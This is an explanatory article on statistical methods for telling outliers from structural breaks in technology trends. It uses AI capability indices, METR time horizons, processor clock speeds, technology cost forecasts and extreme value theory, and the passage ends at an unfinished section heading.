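# Detecting structural breaks in technology capability trends and what they mean for forecasts

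## What is a structural break, and how does it differ from an unusual result?

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates a series of measurements. The term comes from econometrics, where it refers to changes such as a fall in a country's growth rate after an oil shock. Statisticians describe the process with a few parameters, such as the level of the series, how fast it rises, and how widely individual results scatter. A break occurs when one of these parameters changes and stays changed. An unusual result, or outlier, is a single measurement far from the trend, and an unchanged process will occasionally produce one.

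The difference matters to anyone who forecasts a technology by extending its past record. Solar panel prices, processor speeds and the test scores of AI models have all gone through long periods in which extending a straight line on a chart gave a decent forecast. When a result then falls well off the line, the forecaster should keep the line if the result is a fluke. But if the rate of progress has changed, forecasts from the old line will become less accurate every month.

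### The trend line and what it assumes

The simplest trend model is a straight line plus an error:

y(t) = a + bt + error

Here y(t) is the measurement at time t, a is the line's value at time zero, b is the slope (the gain per unit of time), and the error is the gap between the line and the actual result. To extrapolate, a forecaster estimates a and b from past results and calculates the line's value at a later date. This assumes that a and b will stay the same and that the errors will keep averaging zero with the same spread. The simplest version, the fixed-line model, also assumes that a deviation in one period does not affect the next.

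Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fits lines of this kind to its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each AI model one score for general capability. The data are a frontier series, which records only the best result achieved up to each date. For reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the line starts at 137.3 points on 12 September 2024 and rises about 14 points a year. It gives 161.95 for 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.48, about half a point higher. For 1 January 2027, the line gives 170, and Epoch's 90% range for a model that sets a new record on that date is 166 to 176, assuming the parameters do not change.

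### Why forecasters use log scales

Many technologies grow by multiplication: each year's gain is proportional to what is already there. Forecasters therefore usually take the logarithm of the measurement before they fit a line. Take a quantity h that starts at h₀ and doubles every T days:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T), so log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/T

The right-hand side is the trend equation again, with a = log₂ h₀ and b = 1/T. If the doubling time T is constant, the slope b is also constant, so the trend is a straight line. For example, the values 15, 30, 60, 120 and 240 double at each step, so their base-2 logarithms rise by exactly one each time.

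The best-known example comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. That is a slope of 1.76 doublings a year, or annual growth by a factor of about 3.4. The slope would double if the doubling time fell by half.

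One reason to use a log axis is visual. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes, some 3,300 times as long. On an ordinary axis, nearly every model before the last few lies flat along the bottom, and the curve appears to turn sharply upward near the end. That bend is not a structural break, because it would move two years to the right if the chart were redrawn two years later. A log axis also suits the measurement errors. METR (2026) puts its error bars at roughly a factor of two in each direction, so a measured horizon of two hours could be one hour or four, a range that is symmetrical around the measurement only on a log axis.

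Equal distances on a log axis represent equal ratios, but the steps may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Ways to leave the line

Suppose a series has risen by two points each period, from 10 to 18, and the next result is 22 instead of the 20 that the trend predicts. The first row of the table shows the old trend continuing unchanged. The other rows all show 22 in period 5 but differ after that.

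| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend with no surprise | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 |
| Outlier | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 22 | 22 | 24 | 26 |
| Level shift | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 |
| Slope change | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 30 | 34 |
| Change in variance | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 22 | 19 | 27 | 24 |
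| Smooth acceleration | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 22 | 27 | 32 | 39 |

With an *outlier*, a and b stay the same but one error is large. Perhaps a training run went unusually well, or the test questions happened to suit one model. Later results return to the old line. In a frontier series, the record stands until a later result beats it, so here the chart would show a jump, a pause in period 6, and then the old line again.

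A *level shift* is a one-time jump after which the trend continues at its old slope. Only the intercept, *a*, has changed, by two points. A technique that improves every later model by the same amount, but gives no further gain if applied again, would have this effect.

A *slope change* is a lasting change in the rate of progress. In the table, the slope b rises from 2 to 4 at period 4, which is the breakpoint (the date of the break). The slope ratio, the new slope divided by the old, is 2. A level shift puts the series a fixed distance above the old line, but after the slope change in the table, the gap grows by two points every period.

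A *change in variance* alters how widely results scatter around the trend line without changing the line itself. In the first five periods, the scatter is too small to show in whole numbers. After that, results fall two or three points from the line. The central forecast stays the same, but the range around it has to widen, and a result of 22 is no longer unusual.

*Smooth acceleration* involves no break. The last row follows one formula throughout, y = 10 + 0.4t + 0.4t², with constant parameters. Fitting a straight line was a mistake from the start, but an easy one to make, because over the first five periods the curve stays within 1.6 points of the line, and modest noise would hide that difference.

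Whether a series accelerates smoothly depends partly on the axis. Exponential growth is a curve on an ordinary axis and a straight line on a log axis. A sharp change in slope remains on both, because any smooth rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after the breakpoint by the same factor and so preserves their ratio. Some curves, such as hyperbolas, bend upward even on a log axis. METR reports on its running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it tried fitting a hyperbola to the models released from 2019 to March 2025, but a plain exponential fitted much better.

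### A break with a known cause: processor clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic cycles it runs each second. Intel's first Pentium ran at up to 66 megahertz in 1993, and by late 2004 its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz. That is nearly six doublings in under twelve years, or about one every two years. In early 2023 Intel's fastest desktop chip peaked at 6 gigahertz, so speed had risen by only two-thirds of a doubling in eighteen years. The slope ratio, new to old, is about 0.07. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend to 2023 would have expected around 2,000 gigahertz.

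Engineers could call this a break without a statistical test because they knew why it had happened. The power that a switching transistor draws is roughly proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. For decades manufacturers shrank transistors and lowered the voltage together. If every dimension and the voltage shrink by a factor k, capacitance falls by k and frequency can rise by k, so the power of each transistor falls by k². Its area also falls by k². Power per square millimetre therefore stays constant, and a chip of the same size can run faster without producing more heat.

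In the early 2000s the voltage could not go much lower, because transistors with very low voltages leak current even when they are switched off. At a fixed voltage, the same shrink leaves each transistor's power unchanged but fits k² times as many transistors into the same area. Heat per square millimetre then rises by a factor of k² with each generation unless designers hold the frequency down, which they did. In 2004 Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 and turned to chips with several processor cores.

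The mechanism showed that the slope was the parameter that had changed and gave a reason to expect the change to last, which a few disappointing releases could not have done. It also applied to every manufacturer that used the same kind of transistor, so a rival was unlikely to restore the old trend. It did not stop transistors from shrinking, and forecasters could check that the number on a chip kept climbing. However, the physics was more useful for judging whether the trend had broken than for predicting when it would break. Intel had expected the Pentium 4 design to reach 10 gigahertz eventually. Candidate mechanisms for a break in AI capability trends include reasoning models and the use of AI in AI research, but none has an equation as precise as the one for transistors.

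### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

The ECI is calculated from a large table of scores, with AI models down the side and benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, along the top. Most cells are empty because there is little point in giving a new model a test that its predecessors aced, and an old model would score zero on the tests that challenge a new one. The index therefore has to compare models that have taken different tests.

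It does so by assuming that three numbers lie behind each score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores climb as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch's worked example uses two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, where α is 0.08, and about 13 more on ARC-AGI, where α is 0.21. A steep benchmark separates models of similar capability well, but only over a narrow range, outside which every model scores near 0% or near 100%.

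The next step is to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the whole table. Epoch does this with a Bayesian model, which yields a range of plausible values for each number. For each AI model, it publishes the average of the plausible capability values with a 90% interval. An AI model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models have scores on the tests of both.

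Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty changes no expected score, and neither does doubling them all while halving every α. Epoch therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI explains that because these units are arbitrary, a slope in ECI points means nothing by itself, but a change in slope does indicate faster or slower progress. It estimates that the frontier rose 6 points a year with non-reasoning models and 14 with reasoning models, and the useful figure is the ratio, about 2.3. Epoch also refits the entire table when it adds data, so a model's score can change slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

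Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using least squares with a penalty on large parameter values. They found that frontier capability rose in a roughly straight line over time, even though the fit used no release dates or other information about time or computing power. The ECI is useful for finding breaks because the method does not assume the straight trend that a break would interrupt. However, the choice of an S-shaped curve still affects which gains in capability count as equal.

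### How METR builds the time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, instead of estimating it from the models' scores. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and one of the longer tasks, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, in more than 800 timed sessions totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, or the researchers' estimate for the 21 tasks without any.

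Each AI model tries each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve for each model:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI, and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The last step is to plot log h against release date and fit a straight line. Its slope gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

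METR notes that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works on its own for two hours. It also does not mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

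Kwa and colleagues also point out that the errors of different models are strongly correlated. If the suite contains tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long. In the trend equation, such an error mostly changes a and barely affects b, so they trust the growth rate more than any single horizon. This reasoning holds only while the suite can still measure the newest models. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January 2026, but by May it was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a further update, which adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

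The two measures agree fairly well where they overlap. Ho and colleagues predicted the logarithm of the time horizon from their capability score with an R² of 0.85. When the ECI launched, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon, so each additional point multiplies the horizon by a roughly constant factor.

### One point, several futures

In period 5, all four rows of the table have the value 22, so a forecaster can't tell which row it belongs to. By period 8, the value is 26 for the outlier, 28 for the level shift, 34 for the slope change and 39 for the smooth acceleration. If the same rules continue to period 20, the values are 50, 52, 82 and 178.

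Forecasters faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Suppose the horizon had been doubling every four months until then, the pace Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart. If Opus 4.6 was an outlier, the old trend gives a horizon of about 68 hours in February 2027. If it was a level shift, the forecast is 96 hours. If the doubling time had dropped to two months, the forecast is 768 hours, more than four months of full-time work. The measurement was too imprecise to show which was right. Its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and the lower end is below the estimate for GPT-5.2. Correlated errors make the comparison between the two models somewhat more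 precise than that interval suggests, but not precise enough to distinguish an outlier from a faster growth rate.

Further results do not always settle the question. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). This was measured on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which includes unpublished benchmarks and models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone would also fit a single step at Anthropic's Mythos model, with the old rate before and after it, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. A step would raise every later forecast by the same amount, whereas a rate 1.9 times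 as high would nearly double the expected gain each year. The evidence for the higher rate over a step comes from a handful of models that the public cannot test.

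## How large a jump can an unchanged trend produce?

Both explanations of Anthropic's recent results, a single step and a faster rate, assume that the trend changed. A forecaster also has to estimate how often an unchanged trend would produce a jump that large. That depends on the noise, especially on whether the effects of each shock last or fade and on how often very large shocks occur.

### Shocks that fade and shocks that stay

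In the fixed-line model, a deviation in one period has no effect on the next. The random walk with drift instead starts each period from the previous result:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + b + shock

Statisticians call b the drift, and it corresponds to the slope. A shock that lifts the series by three points lifts it permanently. Every shock is therefore a small level shift, so a level shift is not a structural break under this model. Only a change in the drift or in the typical size of the shocks would be a break.

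AI capability series probably contain both lasting and one-off noise. A developer that finds a better training method will use it again in later models, but a lucky match between one model and one set of test questions does not improve later models' scores.

Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, worked out how forecast errors grow in each case. Suppose a forecaster fits the model to n past periods and forecasts k periods ahead, and σ is the standard deviation of a single error or shock. The variance of the forecast error is then approximately:

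fixed line: σ² × (1 + 4/n + 12k/n² + 12k²/n³)

random walk: σ² × (k + k²/n)

In the fixed-line formula, the 1 is the noise in the new result, and the other terms come from uncertainty about the line's level and slope. If the forecaster knew the line exactly, the typical error would be the same at any distance. In the random-walk formula, the k term comes from the k new shocks that accumulate before the forecast date. The k²/n term comes from error in the estimated drift, which is added to the forecast again each period. The table gives the resulting standard deviations for n = 20 and σ = 1.

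| Periods ahead | Fixed line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 6.3 |

Suppose a result is six units above a forecast made ten periods earlier. Under the fixed-line model, that is 4.7 standard deviations, and with normal noise the chance of a result at least that high is less than two in a million. Under the random walk, it is 1.5 standard deviations, and the chance is about 6%.

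How much error the wrong model adds depends on which model is right. If the series follows a fixed line, random-walk forecasts have about twice the squared error of fixed-line forecasts, because they start from the last result and carry its noise forward. Fixed-line forecasts of a random walk are poor at short range, since the series may have moved far from the line. With 200 past periods, Clements and Hendry put their squared error at about 28 times that of the right model one period ahead, falling to 1.2 times at very long range.

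Fitting a fixed line also understates the uncertainty in the slope. In their simulations of random walks 100 periods long, the standard error a line-fitting program would report was about a twelfth of the true uncertainty. A forecaster who trusted that figure could easily mistake ordinary random movement for a change in slope.

We often can't tell from the data which model is right. For British national income from 1870 to 1993, the fixed line gave better forecasts 75 and 100 years ahead, while the random walk did better 25 and 50 years ahead. The fixed line's error bars were generally too narrow, and the random walk's were generally too wide. AI capability series are far shorter than this income series.

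### Forecast errors for 53 technologies

One way to deal with short records is to pool many of them. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They modelled the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift, giving each technology its own drift and shock size.

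They tested the model by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past dates with only the data available then. For each technology and year, they averaged the five most recent yearly changes to get the drift, then forecast the cost in every later year on record. This gave 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, to compare with actual costs.

Forecast errors for the prices of milk and DNA sequencing are not directly comparable, so Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the estimated size of that technology's shocks and by √(k + k²/5), the growth factor from the random-walk formula. If the model is right, the rescaled errors should all follow one distribution, whatever the technology or forecast horizon.

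If yearly shocks are normal and a forecaster estimates their standard deviation from five yearly changes, the forecast error divided by its estimated standard deviation follows a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom. This distribution has fatter tails than the normal because five changes give only a rough estimate of how noisy a technology is. Fewer changes would make the tails fatter still. If the forecaster knows the noise exactly, a result at least 2.9 standard deviations above the forecast has a probability of 0.19%. If the standard deviation is estimated from five changes, the probability is 2.2%, about twelve times as high, solely because the record is short.

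The observed errors grew with distance roughly as the formula predicts, but their mean square was about twice the predicted value. Farmer and Lafond explained the gap with autocorrelation, a tendency for one year's shock to continue into the next. In their extended model, a shock v moves the series by v in the first year and by a further θv in the second. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones well, and the pooled distribution was statistically compatible with the predicted Student t. But they chose 0.63 to fit the errors, so the match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave a θ of about 0.25, which their test rejected.

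For solar modules, whose log price had fallen by 0.10 a year with yearly shocks of 0.15, they forecast a roughly 5% chance that the 2030 price would be above the 2013 price. Setting θ to zero in their formula, which removes the correction for shocks that continue, cuts that chance to 1.3%. Two good years in a row are weaker evidence of a new trend if shocks tend to continue than if they are independent.

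Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that the shocks had fat tails. They simulated random walks with Student t shocks and found that these raised the errors mostly at short horizons, whereas the real errors were too large at every horizon. This is limited evidence about the size of a single surprise, because a sum of many shocks looks more normal than the individual shocks, so forecasts ten years ahead reveal little about fat tails. One and two years ahead, where fat tails would be most visible, the real errors were somewhat larger than even the corrected model predicted, although within its margin of error.

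Farmer and Lafond's data also include some real structural breaks, which they did not remove, so the pooled errors probably overstate the errors of a trend that never changes. Breaks cannot have been the main source of error, though, because forecasts improved steadily as the history was lengthened from 4 yearly changes to 16. If rates of progress had changed often, adding older data would have made the forecasts worse.

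Using a better explanatory variable also removes little of the noise. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared these time trends with Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production. Wright's law did only slightly better, and when one method made a large error, the other usually made a similar one in the same direction.

### From a surprise to the probability of a break

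Suppose a new AI model lands 5.8 points above a fixed line, and earlier results scattered around that line with a standard deviation of 2 points. The surprise is 2.9 standard deviations, about as large as the one from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. All the other inputs here are illustrative. Assume a 5% chance, before the result, that the trend had broken, and a 50% chance of a surprise at least this large if it had. If p is the chance of such a surprise without a break, Bayes' rule gives:

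probability of a break = (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × p)

The probability of a break now depends only on p. If the noise is normal, p is 0.0019 and the probability of a break is 93%. If it follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same standard deviation of 2 points, p is 0.0076 and the probability is 78%. The table shows the same calculation for a smaller and a larger surprise, with the other inputs unchanged.

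| Standard deviations above the line | p, normal | p, Student t | Break, normal | Break, Student t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 54% | 57% |
| 2.9 | 0.0019 | 0.0076 | 93% | 78% |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.0016 | 99.999% | 94% |

At five standard deviations, p is about 5,600 times larger with Student t noise than with normal noise. Far from the centre, doubling the distance cuts the Student t probability to roughly an eighth, while the normal probability falls much faster. The odds of a break are therefore about 92,000 to 1 with normal noise and 16 to 1 with Student t noise. Even 16 to 1 may be too high, because it assumes that a break would produce so large a surprise half the time. If a break did so one time in ten, its probability with Student t noise would be 76%, slightly lower than for the smaller surprise of 2.9 standard deviations.

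The two distributions in the table assign almost the same probability to a result two standard deviations out, and a short series rarely contains anything further out. A forecaster's existing results therefore give very little basis for choosing which column to use, although extreme value theory offers some help in estimating tails.

The prior probability of a break matters about as much as the tail of the noise distribution. Lowering the prior from 5% to 1% reduces the probability of a break after a surprise of 2.9 standard deviations to 73% for normal noise and 40% for Student t noise.

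Persistence can matter more than either. Suppose the 2 points were the standard deviation of each period's shock in a random walk, and the forecaster had forecast four periods ahead. Even if the drift were known perfectly, the forecast error would have a standard deviation of 4 points, so 5.8 points would be only 1.45 standard deviations. With normal shocks and the original 5% prior, the probability of a break would fall to 26%.

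### Large jumps in the history of technology

History might supply a better prior than a guess. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in past technology trends. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. In its example, a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years.

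The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, including 39 of more than a hundred years' progress. Many of these came from trends too irregular to predict. The researchers judged that 14 of the hundred-year jumps, produced by ten events, were clear departures from a well-formed trend. One of those events was the arrival of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power, and in 1945 nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times its power.

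On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were clear hundred-year jumps, but the trends studied were not a representative sample of technology. The project began with around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been sudden, many of them replies to questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). Because people tend to remember and suggest jumps, AI Impacts treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

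Jumps of this size do not fit the random walk model that worked for costs. For transistors, Farmer and Lafond estimated that log cost fell by 0.50 a year, with yearly shocks that had a standard deviation of 0.24. Ten years of progress in a single year would therefore be about 21 standard deviations. For solar modules, it would be nearly 7. Normally distributed shocks would almost never produce a jump of either size, so the historical jumps need some other explanation, such as fat tails, a structural break or a peculiarity of the measure.

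A record that counts only technologies above some threshold can jump even if the underlying technology is improving at an unchanged rate. For example, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liners, a jump equal to 351 years of progress in crossing speed at the previous rate. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years. None of that progress counted towards the record until a plane could fly the whole distance, and by then planes were much faster than ships.

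The size of a jump also depends on the curve the researcher fits to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was a jump of about 400 years when measured against an exponential trend in the size of British warships, but only 11 or 13 years against a hyperbola, which Grace thinks fits the warships better. The jumps within the warship data also disappear when the hyperbola is used.

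Some jumps were the start of a faster trend. In 1987, physicists found a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at over 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the earlier trend in the record temperature. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterward it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Anyone who treated the 1987 result as a one-off would have badly underestimated the record over the next few years.

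Measuring jumps in years works poorly for a fast-moving field, because it divides the surprise by the slope and ignores the noise. The same surprise therefore counts as many more years on a slow trend than on a fast one like AI's. At 14 ECI points a year, the 5.8-point surprise in the example equals five months of progress. A ten-year jump would be 140 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are only 20 points apart. AI Impacts' frequencies are therefore useful for judging the chance of a sudden leap to vastly better AI, but they can't be used to set the 5% prior in the example. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, but that result is consistent with either a steady rise or a much faster one.

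### Watching many series

The calculation with Bayes' rule assumed that the forecaster had picked the series before seeing the result. In practice, researchers follow dozens of benchmarks and several indices, and the most surprising result gets the attention. Suppose they see 100 independent results, none of which comes from a broken trend. The chance that at least one lands 2.9 standard deviations or more above its line is:

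1 − (1 − p)^100

That is 17% for normal noise and 53% for the Student t. With 500 results, the figures are 61% and 98%.

A surprise is weaker evidence of a break if a forecaster hears only that one of the 100 results was this far above its trend. Even if a break were certain to produce such a result somewhere, a 5% prior probability of a break would rise to just 24% with normal noise and 9% with the Student t. For a series chosen in advance, the same surprise gave 93% and 78%.

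One remedy is to treat a result as evidence of a break only if its probability under the unchanged trend is below 0.05%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm among 100 results below 5%. With normal noise, the threshold is 3.3 standard deviations, or 6.6 points in the example, so a 5.8-point jump would not count. With the Student t, it is about 7.5 standard deviations, or 15 points. A threshold that high would miss many real breaks, so it is usually better to choose one or two series in advance and judge the trend by those.

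AI benchmark results are also far from independent. One unusually good model can beat the trend on twenty benchmarks at once, because they all measure the same model. This makes at least one false alarm less likely than the formula suggests, but it also means the twenty results are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. Later models from other developers are better evidence of a break if they also beat the trend, since a lucky training run at one company would not improve its competitors' models.

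## What can extreme value theory tell a forecaster about record results?

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with very large and rare results, and forecasters can use it to estimate how fat a distribution's tail is. It describes the largest values in a sample without requiring the full distribution to be known. Engineers use it to choose the height of a flood wall when they must plan for a flood larger than any on record. The theory rests on two theorems, one about the largest value in a block of data and one about values above a high threshold.

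### The largest value in a block

Suppose a forecaster has many independent measurements from one distribution, divides them into blocks of n, and keeps the largest value M from each block. If F(x) is the probability that a single measurement is at most x, the probability that M is at most x is F(x)^n, since all n measurements must be at most x. M tends to be larger in longer blocks, so statisticians shift and rescale it to find the shape its distribution approaches as n grows.

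If a measurement exceeds x with probability e^(−x), an exponential tail, we subtract log n:

P(M − log n ≤ x) = (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n → exp(−e^(−x))

If it exceeds x with probability x^(−1/ξ), a power-law tail, we divide by n^ξ:

P(M/n^ξ ≤ x) = (1 − x^(−1/ξ)/n)^n → exp(−x^(−1/ξ))

Making the blocks ten times longer adds a fixed 2.3 to the typical maximum if the tail is exponential, but multiplies that maximum by 10^ξ if the tail follows a power law.

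The theorem is that these cases belong to one family. Whenever the rescaled maximum settles into a stable, non-trivial shape, that shape is the generalised extreme value distribution:

G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the location, σ sets the scale, and the shape parameter ξ describes the tail. Normal and exponential noise have ξ = 0, which reduces the formula to exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/σ)), the Gumbel distribution. A negative ξ means there is an upper limit, as with a test score that cannot exceed 100%. A positive ξ means a fat tail, as with the Student t noise in the earlier example, which has three degrees of freedom and ξ = 1/3. The variance is infinite when ξ ≥ 1/2, and the mean is also infinite when ξ ≥ 1.

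### Values above a threshold

Keeping only block maxima wastes data, because the second-largest value in one block may be larger than the maximum of another. The second theorem uses every value above a threshold u. If u is high enough, the amounts by which values exceed it approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + w, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The shape ξ is the same as for the block maxima, and raising the threshold changes only the scale.

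Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, fitted this distribution to 565 armed conflicts from the past two thousand years. For the 331 conflicts above a threshold of 25,000 casualties, they estimated a shape of 1.50 and a scale of 90,620.

These figures are enough to calculate a return level, the size that events exceed once in T years on average. If λ is the yearly number of events above the threshold, the expected number above x in T years is λT × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ). Setting this to one gives:

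x = u + (σ/ξ) × ((λT)^ξ − 1)

The list spans 2,015 years, so about 16.4 conflicts per century passed the threshold. The hundred-year return level is therefore:

25,000 + (90,620/1.50) × (16.4^1.50 − 1) ≈ 4 million casualties

That answer is sensible because conflicts with more than 5 million casualties were on average 93 years apart in the list. The thousand-year level is roughly 125 million, above anything recorded. Changing the shape parameter by two standard errors, with the scale held fixed, lowers that figure to 43 million or raises it to 380 million.

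Extreme value theory reduces the question of how the tail behaves to one number, its shape ξ, but data on AI progress are too sparse to estimate it well. The standard error of an estimated shape is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of values above the threshold. Distinguishing a shape of 1/3 from zero at two standard errors takes 64 such values, or 640 results if only the top tenth exceed the threshold. Ho and colleagues had scores for 179 models, so about 18 would exceed it, and the standard error would be 0.31, almost as large as the difference between 1/3 and zero.

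### Counting records

The theory of records needs less information about the tail. Among n independent draws from one continuous distribution, the largest is equally likely to be in any position. The chance that the latest draw sets a record is therefore 1/n, and the expected number of records is:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

*Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures* (2012) notes that how often records occur in independent draws from the same distribution does not depend on the distribution's shape. Fat tails make records larger but not more frequent. On average, a hundred draws give about five records and a thousand give seven or eight, counting the first draw as a record.

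A drift in the mean changes this. *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (2010) studies draws of the form Y + cn, where Y is independent noise and the mean rises by c with each draw. For Gumbel noise with scale σ, the chance of a record on draw n has a simple formula:

(1 − e^(−c/σ)) / (1 − e^(−nc/σ))

As n grows, this probability levels off at 1 − e^(−c/σ) instead of falling to zero, so records keep arriving at a steady rate. The table gives the expected number of records.

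| Draws | No drift | Drift of 0.1σ per draw | Drift of 0.2σ per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 12.3 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 98 | 183 |

After ten draws, the three columns are almost the same. After a thousand, a forecaster could easily tell from the number of records whether there was a drift and whether it was 0.1σ or 0.2σ. But a steady trend is enough to produce records regularly, so another record by an AI model is not evidence of acceleration.

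The effect of drift also depends on the tail, and *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) works out this effect for each class of extreme value distribution. If ξ is above 1, the largest of n shocks grows roughly like n^ξ, faster than the drift, so one very large early result can remain the record for a very long time even as the average improves.

Persistent shocks can look like a trend. A random walk with no drift sets about 2√(n/π) records in n steps, or 11 in a hundred, close to the 12.3 for independent noise with a small drift. A forecaster who does not know whether shocks last therefore cannot infer the drift from the record count alone. When a random walk has drift, the number of records grows linearly in the direction of the drift and levels off in the other direction, as *Extreme Event Statistics in a Drifting Markov Chain* (2017) confirmed in experimental data.

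### Why a frontier series fits the theory badly

Both theorems in their basic form assume independent draws from an unchanging distribution. A frontier series does not meet these assumptions, because each point is by construction higher than the last, and successive models share data, methods and often a developer. Taking the best result from each year does not help much, because the years from 2019 to 2026 give only eight maxima, and these still follow the upward trend.

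One remedy is to model the trend, for example by letting the location parameter rise as μ = a + bt. A normal distribution with a linear trend describes record temperatures at European and American weather stations well, according to *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*. But those stations have long daily records. A forecaster would have to estimate a, b, σ and ξ together from only eight yearly maxima, and then judge whether b had changed.

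Extreme value theory helps explain how record results can improve even when the typical model does not. If the scores of independent models vary normally around the same mean, the best of 20 models will on average score 1.87 standard deviations above that mean, and the best of 80 will score 2.43 above it. Releasing 80 models in a year instead of 20 would therefore raise the expected record by about half a standard deviation, even if the average model were no better.

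### The dispute over the decline of war

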